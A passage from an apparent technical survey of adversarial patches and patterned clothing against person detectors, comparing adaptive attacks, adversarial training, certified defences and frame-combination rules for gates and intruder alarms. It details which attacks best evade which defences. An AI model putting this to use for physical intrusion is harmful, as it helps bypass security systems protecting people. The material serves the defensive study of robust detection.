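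Ma and colleagues also filmed a person wearing a printed patch, indoors and outdoors, and tested 600 frames. Against YOLOv3, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of frames without a defence and in 17% to 26% with DisPatch. These rates depend on a strict rule that counts a person as hidden if their confidence score is 0.9 or lower. At a threshold of 0.5, both sets of rates would probably be lower.

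The chessboard pattern can also erase small people from the image. If one field covers a whole person, the model has nothing from which to reconstruct them and may fill the field with background. Halving the width of the fields didn't solve the problem, because it left the model with too little context. With the smaller fields, the AP of YOLOv3 against the patch of Thys and colleagues fell from 90.3 to 74.7.

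### Attacks designed for the defence

In most of the tests so far, the attacker ignored the defence. A real attacker who buys the same camera can study both the detector and its defence, and anyone can study a published defence. Defences should therefore be tested against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

Defences for image classifiers have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Its adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated 13 more. The inventors of those defences had already tested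 them with adaptive attacks, but not strong enough ones.

Both papers imply that a tester has to design an adaptive attack, one built around the defence being tested, because a standard attack may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. The tester should also check that the adaptive attack works. An attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore that knowledge, so if an adaptive attack does less damage than an ordinary one, the tester has not found the attacker's best option.

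#### Results with and without knowledge of the defence

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the defences in their benchmark and found that many became much less effective. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was hardly affected. DIFFender held up better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complexity and DIFFender's to its randomness, which make it hard to calculate a good attack. After the failures of 2018, this is a weak reason for confidence, because a better search might find one. They give a stronger reason for confidence in Jedi and Zmask, which detect properties that patches need to be effective, so a patch without those properties is also a weaker attack.

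Jedi was still vulnerable to patterned clothing. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested several defences against such clothing in two ways. They first used videos of real garments designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. They then designed new patterns to fool each defended detector and tested them on computer-generated images of people. The clothing was either AdvTexture or AdvCaT, which looks like ordinary camouflage. The table gives the AP for people.

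| Defence | AdvTexture, ordinary | AdvTexture, adaptive | AdvCaT, ordinary | AdvCaT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 60.8 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Jedi | 80.4 | 2.3 | 92.9 | 0.7 |
| LGS | 0.4 | 3.9 | 98.8 | 4.3 |
| ASD | 85.9 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 99.0 | 29.1 | 100 | 39.6 |
| ASD and adversarial training | 100 | **70.1** | 100 | **54.6** |

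Several defences look close to perfect against ordinary adversarial clothing, but against adaptive clothing, every filter used alone left the AP below 16. The change from real videos to generated images explains little of this drop, since the undefended detector did very badly on both. The results for ordinary adversarial clothing are still useful for judging the risk from an intruder who buys a ready-made shirt, but much less so for one who prepares for a particular camera.

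ASD, the new defence of Zhang and colleagues, measures the contrast between neighbouring pixels at several scales and blurs areas where it is unusually high. For a block of four pixels with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, one of its three measurements is:

horizontal contrast = (b + d − a − c) / 2

A plain grey block gives 0, and a block with a black left half and a white right half gives 1. For larger scales, the method combines the pixels of each block and repeats the calculation.

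An attacker could try to avoid the filter with a low-contrast pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined ASD, which is meant to handle strong patterns, with a detector trained against faint perturbations. They proved that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the contrast of the perturbation at scale i can't exceed 2ⁱ × ε, so faint changes stay faint at every scale. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, the filter alone left the AP at 58.8 under the most damaging of three adaptive attacks, and the combination left it at 88.0.

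#### An adaptive test that is hard to interpret

Ma and colleagues also tested DisPatch with adaptive attacks, and YOLOv3's AP with the defence stayed at 90 or above against the patch of Thys and colleagues. But the adaptive patches were weaker than the ordinary patch. Without any defence, they left the AP at 76 to 86, while the ordinary patch reduced it to 49.8.

Ma and colleagues tried to design a patch that would both fool the detector and survive the rebuilding, and found that these two goals conflicted almost throughout the search. This may be a real strength of the defence, or it may mean that the search was poor, since an attacker would use the ordinary patch if it did more damage. According to Ma and colleagues, the inventors of NutNet had seen the same conflict when attacking their own defence, yet Zheng and colleagues later found NutNet more vulnerable than DIFFender. DisPatch needs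 a similar test by people who did not invent it.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training avoids some of these problems because it changes the detector's weights and adds no separate filter to bypass. The detector's gradients also remain available, so a tester can attack it directly. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended the method from classifiers to detectors. Detectors complicate the method because they learn to classify objects and place boxes at the same time, and the two goals can interfere with each other.

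Progress since then has been slow. RobustDet adjusts the detector's internal calculations depending on whether an image appears to be attacked. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, RobustDet does better than earlier adversarial training but still loses at least 20 points of mAP under attack. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that starting from a backbone already trained on attacked images was essential for a robust detector.

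Training also tends to protect best against the attacks it used. Lébé and colleagues warn that detectors trained for one goal and one size of perturbation may not resist others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tried to cover a wider range by combining local patches with faint changes to the whole image:

training image = x + M · p + g

Here x is the original image, p is a strong local perturbation, M selects the pixels it applies to, and g is a perturbation of at most 4/255 on every input. For each object that receives a patch, PBCAT picks a random position inside the object's box, divides the patch into 64 squares, and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the detector most. Half of the objects receive no patch, so that the detector also learns from ordinary ones.

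The table shows the AP for people with a Faster R-CNN. All the attacks were adaptive.

| Training | Unaltered images | Patch of Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With faint perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | **77.6** | **60.2** | **56.4** |

PBCAT lowers AP on unaltered photographs by less than one point. Ten defences that did not use adversarial training reached at most 64.4 against the patch and 6.0 against either kind of clothing. PBCAT's clothing results are the most impressive because its training included no clothing patterns.

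The faint perturbations were essential. A detector trained only with local patches scored 35.4 against the patch and less than 2 against the clothing, about the same as with ordinary training. Larger training patches didn't help either. In a version with 16 squares, doubling the patch's width reduced the AP against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that the network lacked the capacity to learn from such images, or that the patches covered too much of each object.

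Results also varied between detectors. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, PBCAT raised the AP against the patch only from 53.9 to 58.0. With DN-DETR, a transformer detector, it reached an AP of 56.3 against the patch but 16.8 against AdvTexture. The results of Li and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues are not fully independent, since the two teams share several members, one of whom also helped design both kinds of clothing.

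Detectors trained to resist adversarial patches can still be vulnerable to new ones. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained YOLOv10 on the current patches and then made new ones for the hardened detector. Detectors from later rounds did better than earlier ones, but each newer generation of patches still reduced their accuracy. A device that never receives updates would have only the protection its manufacturer had developed by the time it shipped.

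### Running a defence on a small device

Defences take anywhere from almost no time to more than half a minute per image. The measurements come from different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Defence | Time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No extra time | Any |
| ASD, one setting | 0.8 ms extra | Desktop graphics card |
| ASD, four settings combined | 34 ms extra | Desktop graphics card |
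| NutNet | 71 ms | Zheng and colleagues' computer |
| DisPatch | 0.32 s extra | Data-centre graphics card |
| PAD | About 30 s | Zheng and colleagues' computer |

PAD is far too slow for any entrance, and DisPatch would need hardware that costs much more than a typical door camera. Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch mainly for searching recorded video. NutNet could keep up with a live camera when run on a computer, but its speed on a small board is unknown.

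*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed for small hardware. It divides the image into overlapping squares, looks for squares whose statistics differ from the rest, and simplifies their content. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a compact board with its own graphics processor, this took 1.4 seconds per image for person detection. That might be acceptable at a gate where visitors wait anyway, but it is too slow for monitoring people who walk through an area.

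PatchBlock raised detection on INRIA from 14.28% to 92.86%, but the evidence is limited. These figures match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have included very few people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the defence, but they report results only for standard patches.

Even that board is far more powerful than the microcontrollers that run the smallest person detectors. These have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory, too little for a diffusion model or Segment Anything. The contrast calculation in ASD could fit, because it consists mostly of additions. On a 96-by-96-pixel image, calculating contrast at three scales takes roughly 36,000 additions, while the detector itself needs millions of multiplications. But nobody has shown that ASD works at that resolution, where a distant person may be only eleven pixels high. ASD also failed against adaptive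 clothing when used without adversarial training.

Adversarial training is the only one of these defences that adds no work after installation, but small models may lose accuracy. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because no suitable pre-trained backbones existed for it. Zhang and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 this way after replacing its backbone with a widely used standard one, but its AP on unaltered INRIA images was only 66, compared with 96 for their Faster R-CNN. The person-presence model that Costa and Pinto hardened lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy, so a small device would make many more mistakes in normal use for partial protection against a rare attack.

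A gate that opens when somebody is present can avoid part of this trade-off. Its tiny detector can wake a larger, defended model, which has to confirm that somebody is there before the gate opens. A delay of a second does little harm. In an intruder alarm, images in which the tiny detector misses an intruder would never reach the larger model, so the defended model has to examine images continuously. This requires a more powerful device or a connection to one.

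## Defences with mathematical guarantees

Testing a defence with attacks can show that it fails, but not that it will withstand an attack nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that the detector will still report the object in a given image under any attack in a stated class, such as one square patch covering up to 1% of the picture. The proof holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and the defence.

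Each proof, or certificate, covers one object in one image. Researchers try to certify every object in a set of labelled test images and report the certified recall, which is the share of real objects that receive a certificate. An object without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to show it. Certified recall is therefore a lower limit on recall under the worst permitted attack, while an attack test gives an upper limit.

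### Limiting how fast a score can change

Suppose that a detector's output f can change by at most L for each unit of perturbation:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L × ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, and L is called the Lipschitz constant. If the output is m above the threshold, an attacker has to lower it by m to hide the object, which requires a perturbation of size at least m/L.

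The linear detector from the theory section had 27,648 weights of size 0.001 and a total of 0.49, with the threshold at zero, so m is 0.49. For a linear model, L is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.166 here, so m/L is 2.95. An attacker who spreads that distance evenly across the inputs changes each one by about 4.5 brightness steps. The detector therefore withstands any perturbation of up to four steps per input, but not the eight steps that researchers usually allow in experiments.

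Patches far exceed this limit. A patch of 24 by 24 pixels that changes each colour value by half the brightness range has a distance of 20.8, seven times the certified distance. These certificates are therefore useful against faint changes on the camera link but of little use against printed patterns.

For a network with many layers, L is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the product is about a million, and the certified distance shrinks to almost zero. A useful bound requires layers that hardly amplify changes, which designers have to build in before training.

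### LipSSD

Lébé and colleagues did this for SSD, the one-stage detector. In their LipSSD, nearly every layer that leads to the class scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If they limited only a layer's largest amplification factor, the gradients would shrink from layer to layer and the network would be hard to train, so they keep all of a layer's factors close to 1.

LipSSD, however, is not a certified detector. Its designers calculated no certificates, and they left the part that positions the boxes unconstrained because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict coordinates. They measured robustness only by running attacks. The table gives mAP for ordinary SSD and LipSSD on VOC, on the driving dataset KITTI and on LARD, which contains simulated views of runways.

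| Dataset and permitted distance | Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| VOC, 3.0 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 21.1 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| LARD, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| LARD, 1.0 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 |

The KITTI result, which looks close to ideal, came from a very faint attack. A distance of 1.0, spread evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, changes each input value by about a seventh of a brightness step. At a distance of 3.0, the vanishing attack reduced LipSSD's mAP to 64.9 and ordinary SSD's to 1.6.

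On VOC, LipSSD lost 22 points of mAP without any attack. A variant with a looser limit lost only 14 points, but its mAP under the vanishing attack was only 19.5. One likely reason for the losses is that the constraints rule out using a backbone pretrained on a larger dataset.

Training takes about twice as long as for ordinary SSD, but the finished detector runs at the same speed. The approach therefore suits small devices, which are too limited to run extra passes. However, a manufacturer who wanted certificates would have to calculate them for the quantised version.

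Certifying a presence check could be easier than certifying a full detector. If the bound guarantees that one candidate's "person" score stays above the threshold, the detector will report a person somewhere in the image, even if the attacker can move the boxes, because non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box. For models that answer only "person" or "no person", the bound m/L applies directly. It is not known whether a network of a few hundred kilobytes would stay accurate enough under the constraint.

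### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified defence for object detectors. Its method, median smoothing, also limits how fast the output can change, but works with any existing detector. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, removes most of the noise with a filter and runs the detector on every copy. The final output is the median of the results, taken separately for each edge of a box and for its label.

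A perturbation that is small compared with the noise changes the set of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't move the median far. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the perturbation a distance of at most ε, the median under attack stays between two percentiles of the results without an attack:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the left edge of a person's box lies between pixels 190 and 215 in the middle 85% of the copies, no permitted perturbation can move the median edge out of that range. The method estimates the percentiles from a sample, so each bound holds with 99.999% confidence instead of certainty.

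The defence lowered YOLOv3's AP on COCO without an attack from 48.7 to 32.0, and the certified AP was only 4.2. The permitted perturbation was tiny, equivalent to changing one colour value of a single pixel by about a third of the brightness range. Each image took 2,000 passes through the detector.

The true robustness is probably much better than the bound of 4.2. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with Xie and colleagues' method, recall fell by only 1.1%. They concluded that the bound is loose, but a stronger attack might have done more damage.

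### DetectorGuard

Neither approach helps much against a patch, because the attacker can change the pixels inside it by any amount. Certificates against patches rely instead on the patch covering only one part of the image.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a second network to an ordinary detector. Each feature in the second network depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only the features near it. On an image of 416 by 416 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can affect roughly 64 of the 2,304 features. The second network produces a map of where it estimates objects are, and DetectorGuard compares this map with the detector's boxes. It raises an alert if the map shows an object where the detector reports none.

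For the proof, Xiang and Mittal set every feature the patch could reach to zero, the worst possible value, and check whether the map still shows the object. They repeat this for every patch position. If the object always remains on the map, the system will either detect it or raise an alert. Certified recall on VOC with YOLOv4 was 24.6% for patches far from the object and 7.5% for patches on it.

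An alert is a weaker result than a detection. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that systems which only warn of an attack often need a fallback procedure. A burglar alarm could treat an alert as an intruder, but DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 0.9% to 4.0% of unaltered images. At 1%, a camera that checks one image per second would raise 36 false alerts an hour. A camera watching an empty yard would probably raise fewer, since many of DetectorGuard's false alerts came from real objects that the ordinary detector had missed.

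### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence against patches that always gives an answer instead of an alert. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, masking a different side in each. An ordinary detector then runs on these 120 copies and the original. The masks do not depend on the size, shape or position of the patch, which a defender can't know in advance.

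Suppose the image from the gate example is 620 pixels wide and 465 high, so the lines are 20 pixels apart horizontally and 15 vertically. The person's box runs from 200 to 300 across and from 100 to 400 down. A square patch on the chest, 54 pixels wide, runs from 223 to 277 across and from 170 to 224 down. It covers 1% of the image and would be about 30 centimetres wide in reality.

Covering everything above the line at 225 removes the whole patch and leaves the lower 58% of the person visible. The other masks that remove the patch leave less of the person. If the detector can recognise a person from the waist down, the attack fails. If the same patch were on a wall well to the right of the person, one mask would remove it and leave the whole person visible.

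#### The proof

When a mask covers the whole patch, the masked copy is the same with and without the attack, so the detector's output is the same too. A tester can therefore run the detector on the masked copies of an unaltered image and look for a box on the person. The attacker can't stop the detector from finding that box.

The system still has to merge the boxes from 121 images, and the attacker might try to make it discard the correct box. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked copy only if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the original image. A fake box that removes the correct one must therefore cover part of the person.

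In the example, the box around the lower body has an area of 100 × 175 = 17,500 square pixels. Any box that replaces it must overlap it by more than 10,500 square pixels, which is 35% of the person's full box. If nothing replaces it, the system may merge it with similar boxes, but this only enlarges it. Either way, the output contains a "person" box that covers more than 35% of the person.

This check covers one patch position, so the tester repeats it for every permitted position and issues a certificate only if all of them pass.

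#### Certified recall

Xiang and colleagues compared ObjectSeeker with DetectorGuard for one square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the thresholds so that, without an attack, the detector found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO. An object counts as certified if the guaranteed box covers any part of it. The table gives certified recall, in per cent, with YOLOR, a one-stage detector.

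| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, any label, VOC | ObjectSeeker, correct label, VOC | ObjectSeeker, correct label, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Close to the object | 25.1 | 49.8 | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| On the object | 12.0 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 15.5 |

Across both datasets and two detectors, ObjectSeeker raised certified recall by about 10 to 40 percentage points when detections counted regardless of their label. Average precision on unaltered images, which does require correct labels, fell by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. A presence check needs the correct label but not a well-fitting box, so counting any overlap with the object as a success suits it better than the usual accuracy measures.

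The last row applies to an intruder who wears or carries a patch, and its guarantee is the weakest. Of 100 objects in VOC, the detector finds 80 without an attack, and the proof covers 18. The proof covers so few partly because many objects are small. Almost 10% of the objects in VOC and 47% in COCO are smaller than the patch, so it could cover them completely. Larger objects have higher certified rates.

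The proof also assumes a single patch, so it may not cover an intruder with one pattern on the chest and another on a bag. Certified recall on VOC fell to 5.1% with two patches of half the size that could be placed on the object. This figure is not a full guarantee, because Xiang and colleagues checked only a small sample of the possible positions on 200 images.

Masking helps least against patterned clothing such as AdvTexture, which did the most damage in the comparative tests. The pattern covers most of the body, so any mask that removes all of it also removes most of the person.

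### Certified detectors since 2025

Progress on certified object detectors has been modest. Lébé and colleagues describe two examples from 2025, both outside security. Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a runway detector based on YOLOv2 on 128-by-128-pixel crops. They used interval bound propagation, which replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range for every layer. If the lowest possible score is above the threshold, the attack can't hide the object. Cohen and colleagues calculated how badly a perturbation could displace the box of a detector that looks for a single object.

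Lébé and colleagues consider such methods too limited for large detectors. Small presence detectors may be better candidates, because the ranges usually widen with every layer and these networks have few layers. The manufacturer would do the calculation before sale, so it would not slow the device down.

More of the recent work concerns image classifiers, which resemble the smallest presence detectors. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch certificates to classifiers that list everything present in an image, and gives lower bounds on precision and recall. *CertMask* (2025) reduces computation by choosing masks more efficiently, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed warnings to images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. This could matter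 for tiny person detectors, which often make such errors.

Most masking certificates have another weakness, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to remove in *MRCert*. The tester issues the certificate for an unaltered image, but the image from a camera in use may already contain a patch. The usual check requires the model to give the same answer for every masked copy as for the full image. If a patch has changed the answer for the full image, the answer for the copy with the patch masked out will differ, and the check fails. The defence may still give the right answer, but nobody can tell from the image that the answer is guaranteed.

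MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can issue certificates for images with one patch. It reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. A gate could use these certificates, for instance by calling a guard whenever an image has no certificate, but MRCert does not yet work for detectors that output bounding boxes.

### False reports

The guarantees of DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker cover only hiding attacks. Xiang and Mittal chose hiding attacks because they regard them as the most fundamental threat, and they give the example of a self-driving car that misses another car. For a gate that opens when it detects somebody, the dangerous attack is the appearing attack.

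ObjectSeeker could make appearing attacks easier, because it adds detections from 120 masked copies of the image, and one false box in any of them may be enough. It requires higher confidence for detections in these copies (with YOLOR on VOC, 0.9 when the threshold for the original image is 0.5). This makes false boxes less likely but provides no guarantee against them.

Xiang and Mittal suggest sending every detected box to a second, robust classifier to remove boxes that contain only background. They describe this as an empirical defence. The defence may still report the patch itself as an object, which they consider acceptable because a patch has no correct label, but at a gate this would be a security failure.

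Median smoothing is an exception because its certified precision includes an upper limit on how many objects an attacker could make the detector report, though with a certified AP of 4.2, this guarantees little in practice. Certificates for yes-or-no models also cover both answers, so they can prove that "no person" will remain "no person".

No certificate based on a single image can fully protect a detector against patches. If a patch is large enough to hold a realistic picture of a person, an empty scene with that patch can have the same pixels as a scene with a real person of that size, so the detector must give both the same answer. A guarantee against such patches is possible only if the detector ignores people who appear that small, which might be acceptable at a door panel but not in a yard.

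### Passes per image on small hardware

Masking and smoothing defences run the detector many times on each image. Xiang and colleagues got ObjectSeeker to process 25 images per second by using 40 masks instead of 120, smaller images and eight graphics cards, and certified recall for distant patches hardly changed. DetectorGuard only about doubles the running time on one graphics card.

The microcontroller boards that Huckelberry and colleagues tested took roughly 0.04 to 0.16 seconds to run a model that only reports whether a person is present. At that rate, 121 passes would take about 5 to 19 seconds, and the 2,000 passes of median smoothing would take one to five minutes. A detector that draws boxes around objects would take longer. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying the defence to only some frames, which could work for a yard that takes half a minute to cross but not for a door that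 someone passes through in two seconds.

### The value of a partial guarantee

A certified recall of 18% is not directly comparable to the AP of 60 to 78 that adversarial training kept under adaptive attacks. The 18% will still hold after researchers invent better attacks of the same kind, while the AP can only fall. Xiang and colleagues also point out that their proof covers patches with any pixel values, though no printer and camera could reproduce those values exactly. Recall against real patches should therefore be higher than the certified rate.

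If an alarm sounds on any single detection, a low certified rate per image can give a good guarantee over an intruder's whole walk through the camera's view, because the proof has to cover only one frame for the alarm to sound, whatever is printed on the patch. An intruder who approaches the camera becomes larger in the image and therefore easier to certify, although the patch grows as well. Xiang and colleagues did not measure certified rates for walks, so it is unclear how often the proof would cover at least one frame.

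These arguments justify preferring a partial guarantee to an untested claim, but not relying on the guarantee alone. An attacker can choose an attack that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as wearing patterned clothing or two patches. ObjectSeeker works with any detector, including one hardened by adversarial training, so an operator could combine a guarantee with a well-tested defence if the hardware can manage the extra passes.

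Certified rates measured on VOC poorly predict the rates at a particular entrance. An operator with access to the model could photograph volunteers at different spots in front of the installed camera, mark their positions in the images and run the certification on them. The results would show at which spots a single patch of a given size can't hide a person, and at which spots the system has no such guarantee.

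## Safeguards around the detector, and the standards that test them

A detector's mistake lets an intruder in only if the rest of the system acts on it. Before opening the gate, the system usually applies a rule for combining frames, and it may also rely on a second sensor, a guard, or a default for unclear cases. Any of these can stop an attack that fools the detector, but a badly chosen one can make the attack easier.

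### Systems that remember a detection

Wang and colleagues ran a separate test of the memory that they think protects many commercial cars from hiding attacks. They parked each car, held a traffic sign in its view for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which links detection boxes from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it is last detected.

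This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could store a detection. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. Wang and colleagues model this by dividing the approach to the sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the system to store a detection. If a hiding attack succeeds in stretch i with probability hᵢ and an appearing attack with probability aᵢ, then over the whole approach:

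hiding succeeds = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing succeeds 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that appearing is never harder than hiding when the probabilities are equal. Intuitively, an attack that works in every stretch also works in at least one.

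They applied the model to printed stop signs filmed outdoors, using detectors whose weights the attacker knew. The 2018 sticker method hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 6.6%, mainly because it worked in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Memory also reversed the ranking of two attacks from the 2019 SIB paper. The hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing attack.

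### Combining ten frames

The same calculation applies to a presence check that combines ten frames. In their mock shop, Na and colleagues measured per-frame success rates of 77.6% for hiding fruit and 44.6% for making false fruit appear. For now, we assume that a person detector has the same rates and that the frames are independent.

If a detection in any one of ten frames counts as presence, a hiding attack has to succeed in all ten, which happens with probability 0.776¹⁰, or about 8%. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.554¹⁰, or 99.7%. If the system instead requires a detection in all ten frames, an appearing attack succeeds with probability 0.446¹⁰, or about 0.03%, but a hiding attack almost always succeeds because it needs only one missed frame.

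| Detections needed in ten frames | Hiding succeeds (%) | Appearing succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 99.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 95 | 49 |
| 10 | Almost 100 | 0.03 |

No row protects well against both attacks, so the rule has to fit the kind of check. An absence-required check, such as an intruder alarm, should react to a single detection, while a presence-required check, such as a gate that opens for a face, should require many detections. A gate that admits exactly one person needs both rules, so it should open only if the detector finds one person in all ten frames and a second person in none.

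Both rules increase the detector's ordinary errors. If a detector finds a legitimate visitor in 95% of frames, a gate that requires ten detections out of ten opens at the first attempt only 60% of the time. If a detector gives a false report in 1% of frames of an empty yard, an alarm that needs only one detection sounds in almost 10% of ten-frame groups. These figures also assume independent frames.

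The 0.03% chance of success applies to a single attempt. A camera that records 30 frames per second and groups them in tens gives an attacker 180 attempts per minute, which raises the chance of at least one success in that minute to about 5%. A gate therefore also needs a limit on attempts, or a pause after each failure.

The rule for combining frames also affects how much a better detector helps. With a one-detection rule, a defence that lowers a hiding attack's per-frame success rate from 77.6% to 60% lowers the attack's success rate over ten frames from 8% to 0.6%. If a defence lowers an appearing attack's per-frame success rate from 44.6% to 20%, the attack still succeeds over ten frames 89% of the time. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that, for cars, a defence has to work only once to stop a hiding attack but every time to stop an appearing attack.

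### Why similar frames weaken the benefit

Real frames are not independent. At 30 frames per second, ten frames cover a third of a second, and a person walks only about half a metre in that time. Distance, angle and light hardly change, so a pattern that works in the first frame will probably work in the tenth. If all ten frames gave the same result, hiding attacks would succeed 77.6% of the time and appearing attacks 44.6%, whatever the rule.

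Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the ten frames provide only as much information as two independent ones. Requiring a detection in every frame then reduces the success rate of appearing attacks to 20%, rather than 0.03%. Accepting a detection in any one frame reduces the success rate of hiding attacks to 60%, rather than 8%. Each rule still helps the kind of check it suits, but much less than it would if all ten frames were independent.

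The averages cause a similar problem, because the detector in the shop never reported some of the target products. If a patch always worked for 44.6% of targets and never for the rest, combining frames would make no difference, because every frame of a given target would give the same result. The per-frame rate for a person or a face could be much higher or lower than 44.6%.

Operators can make frames less alike by spacing them out in time. Ten frames over five seconds show a walking person at several distances and angles, so a pattern meant to hide that person from the detector has to work under more conditions. Spacing helps much less against a printed face that an attacker holds still in front of a door panel.

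### Checking movement over time

A system can also use a sequence of frames to test whether a detection makes sense. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a check designed for self-driving cars. A small neural network predicts an object's class from its track alone, which is the position, height and width of its box in successive frames. Five frames are enough for a prediction. If the detector reports a person but the track looks like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

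The table gives the share of successful mislabelling attacks that PercepGuard detected when an attacker used a patch to make a car look like a person. Man and colleagues used real driving videos for the first two rows and a simulation for the others.

| What the attacker does | What PercepGuard uses | Attacks detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check | Boxes | 99.6–100 |
| Adapts the patch to the check | Boxes | 85.7–98.7 |
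| Adapts the patch to the check | Boxes and speeds | 99.4 |
| Also falsifies the speed sensor and the lidar | Boxes and speeds | 72.7 |

Lidar measures distances with laser light. Adding speeds helps because a "person" who keeps up with a fast-moving car is implausible, whatever the shape of the bounding box. Without speeds, an attacker who could alter most of the scene with a projector escaped detection more than half the time.

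Man and colleagues also drove behind a truck with a television on its back, and used a projector in other runs. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, missing two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Some of these attacks used ordinary photographs of people, with no calculated pattern, and the detector recognised a person in 63% of the trials with the television.

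In normal driving, PercepGuard raised false alarms for about 5% of objects in the real videos and 8% in the simulation. At 5%, a camera that tracks 200 objects a day would produce ten false alarms. Man and colleagues recommend using an alarm to report an anomaly to the car's planning software, rather than to make the software ignore the object, because the object may be real.

This kind of check has a serious gap for intruder alarms, because a hiding attack that removes a person's box completely leaves no track to examine. Man and colleagues state that their method does not apply to such attacks. It could help only when the detector still reports the intruder under another label, such as "dog". *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of consistency check, but it too is designed to detect misclassification.

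Movement checks are more promising against appearing attacks, though nobody has shown how well they would work at a gate. They could catch a poster on a wall, because it does not approach the camera as a visitor would, but an attacker could carry the poster towards the camera. A fixed camera also has no changes in its own speed that a check could compare with the object's track.

The size of the bounding box may help reveal a false detection. Na and colleagues found that when a patch was in the background, its size limited the size of the false box. At a door with a fixed camera, the system could reject any "person" far too small for where they seem to stand. An attacker would then need a much larger print, which is harder to carry and easier for people to notice.

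### A second kind of sensor

A sensor that does not use camera images can detect what an image-based check misses. Man and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using lidar to confirm whether something is in front of a car when the camera reports nothing. In a yard, a much cheaper heat-based motion sensor could do the same job, since a printed pattern doesn't hide body heat.

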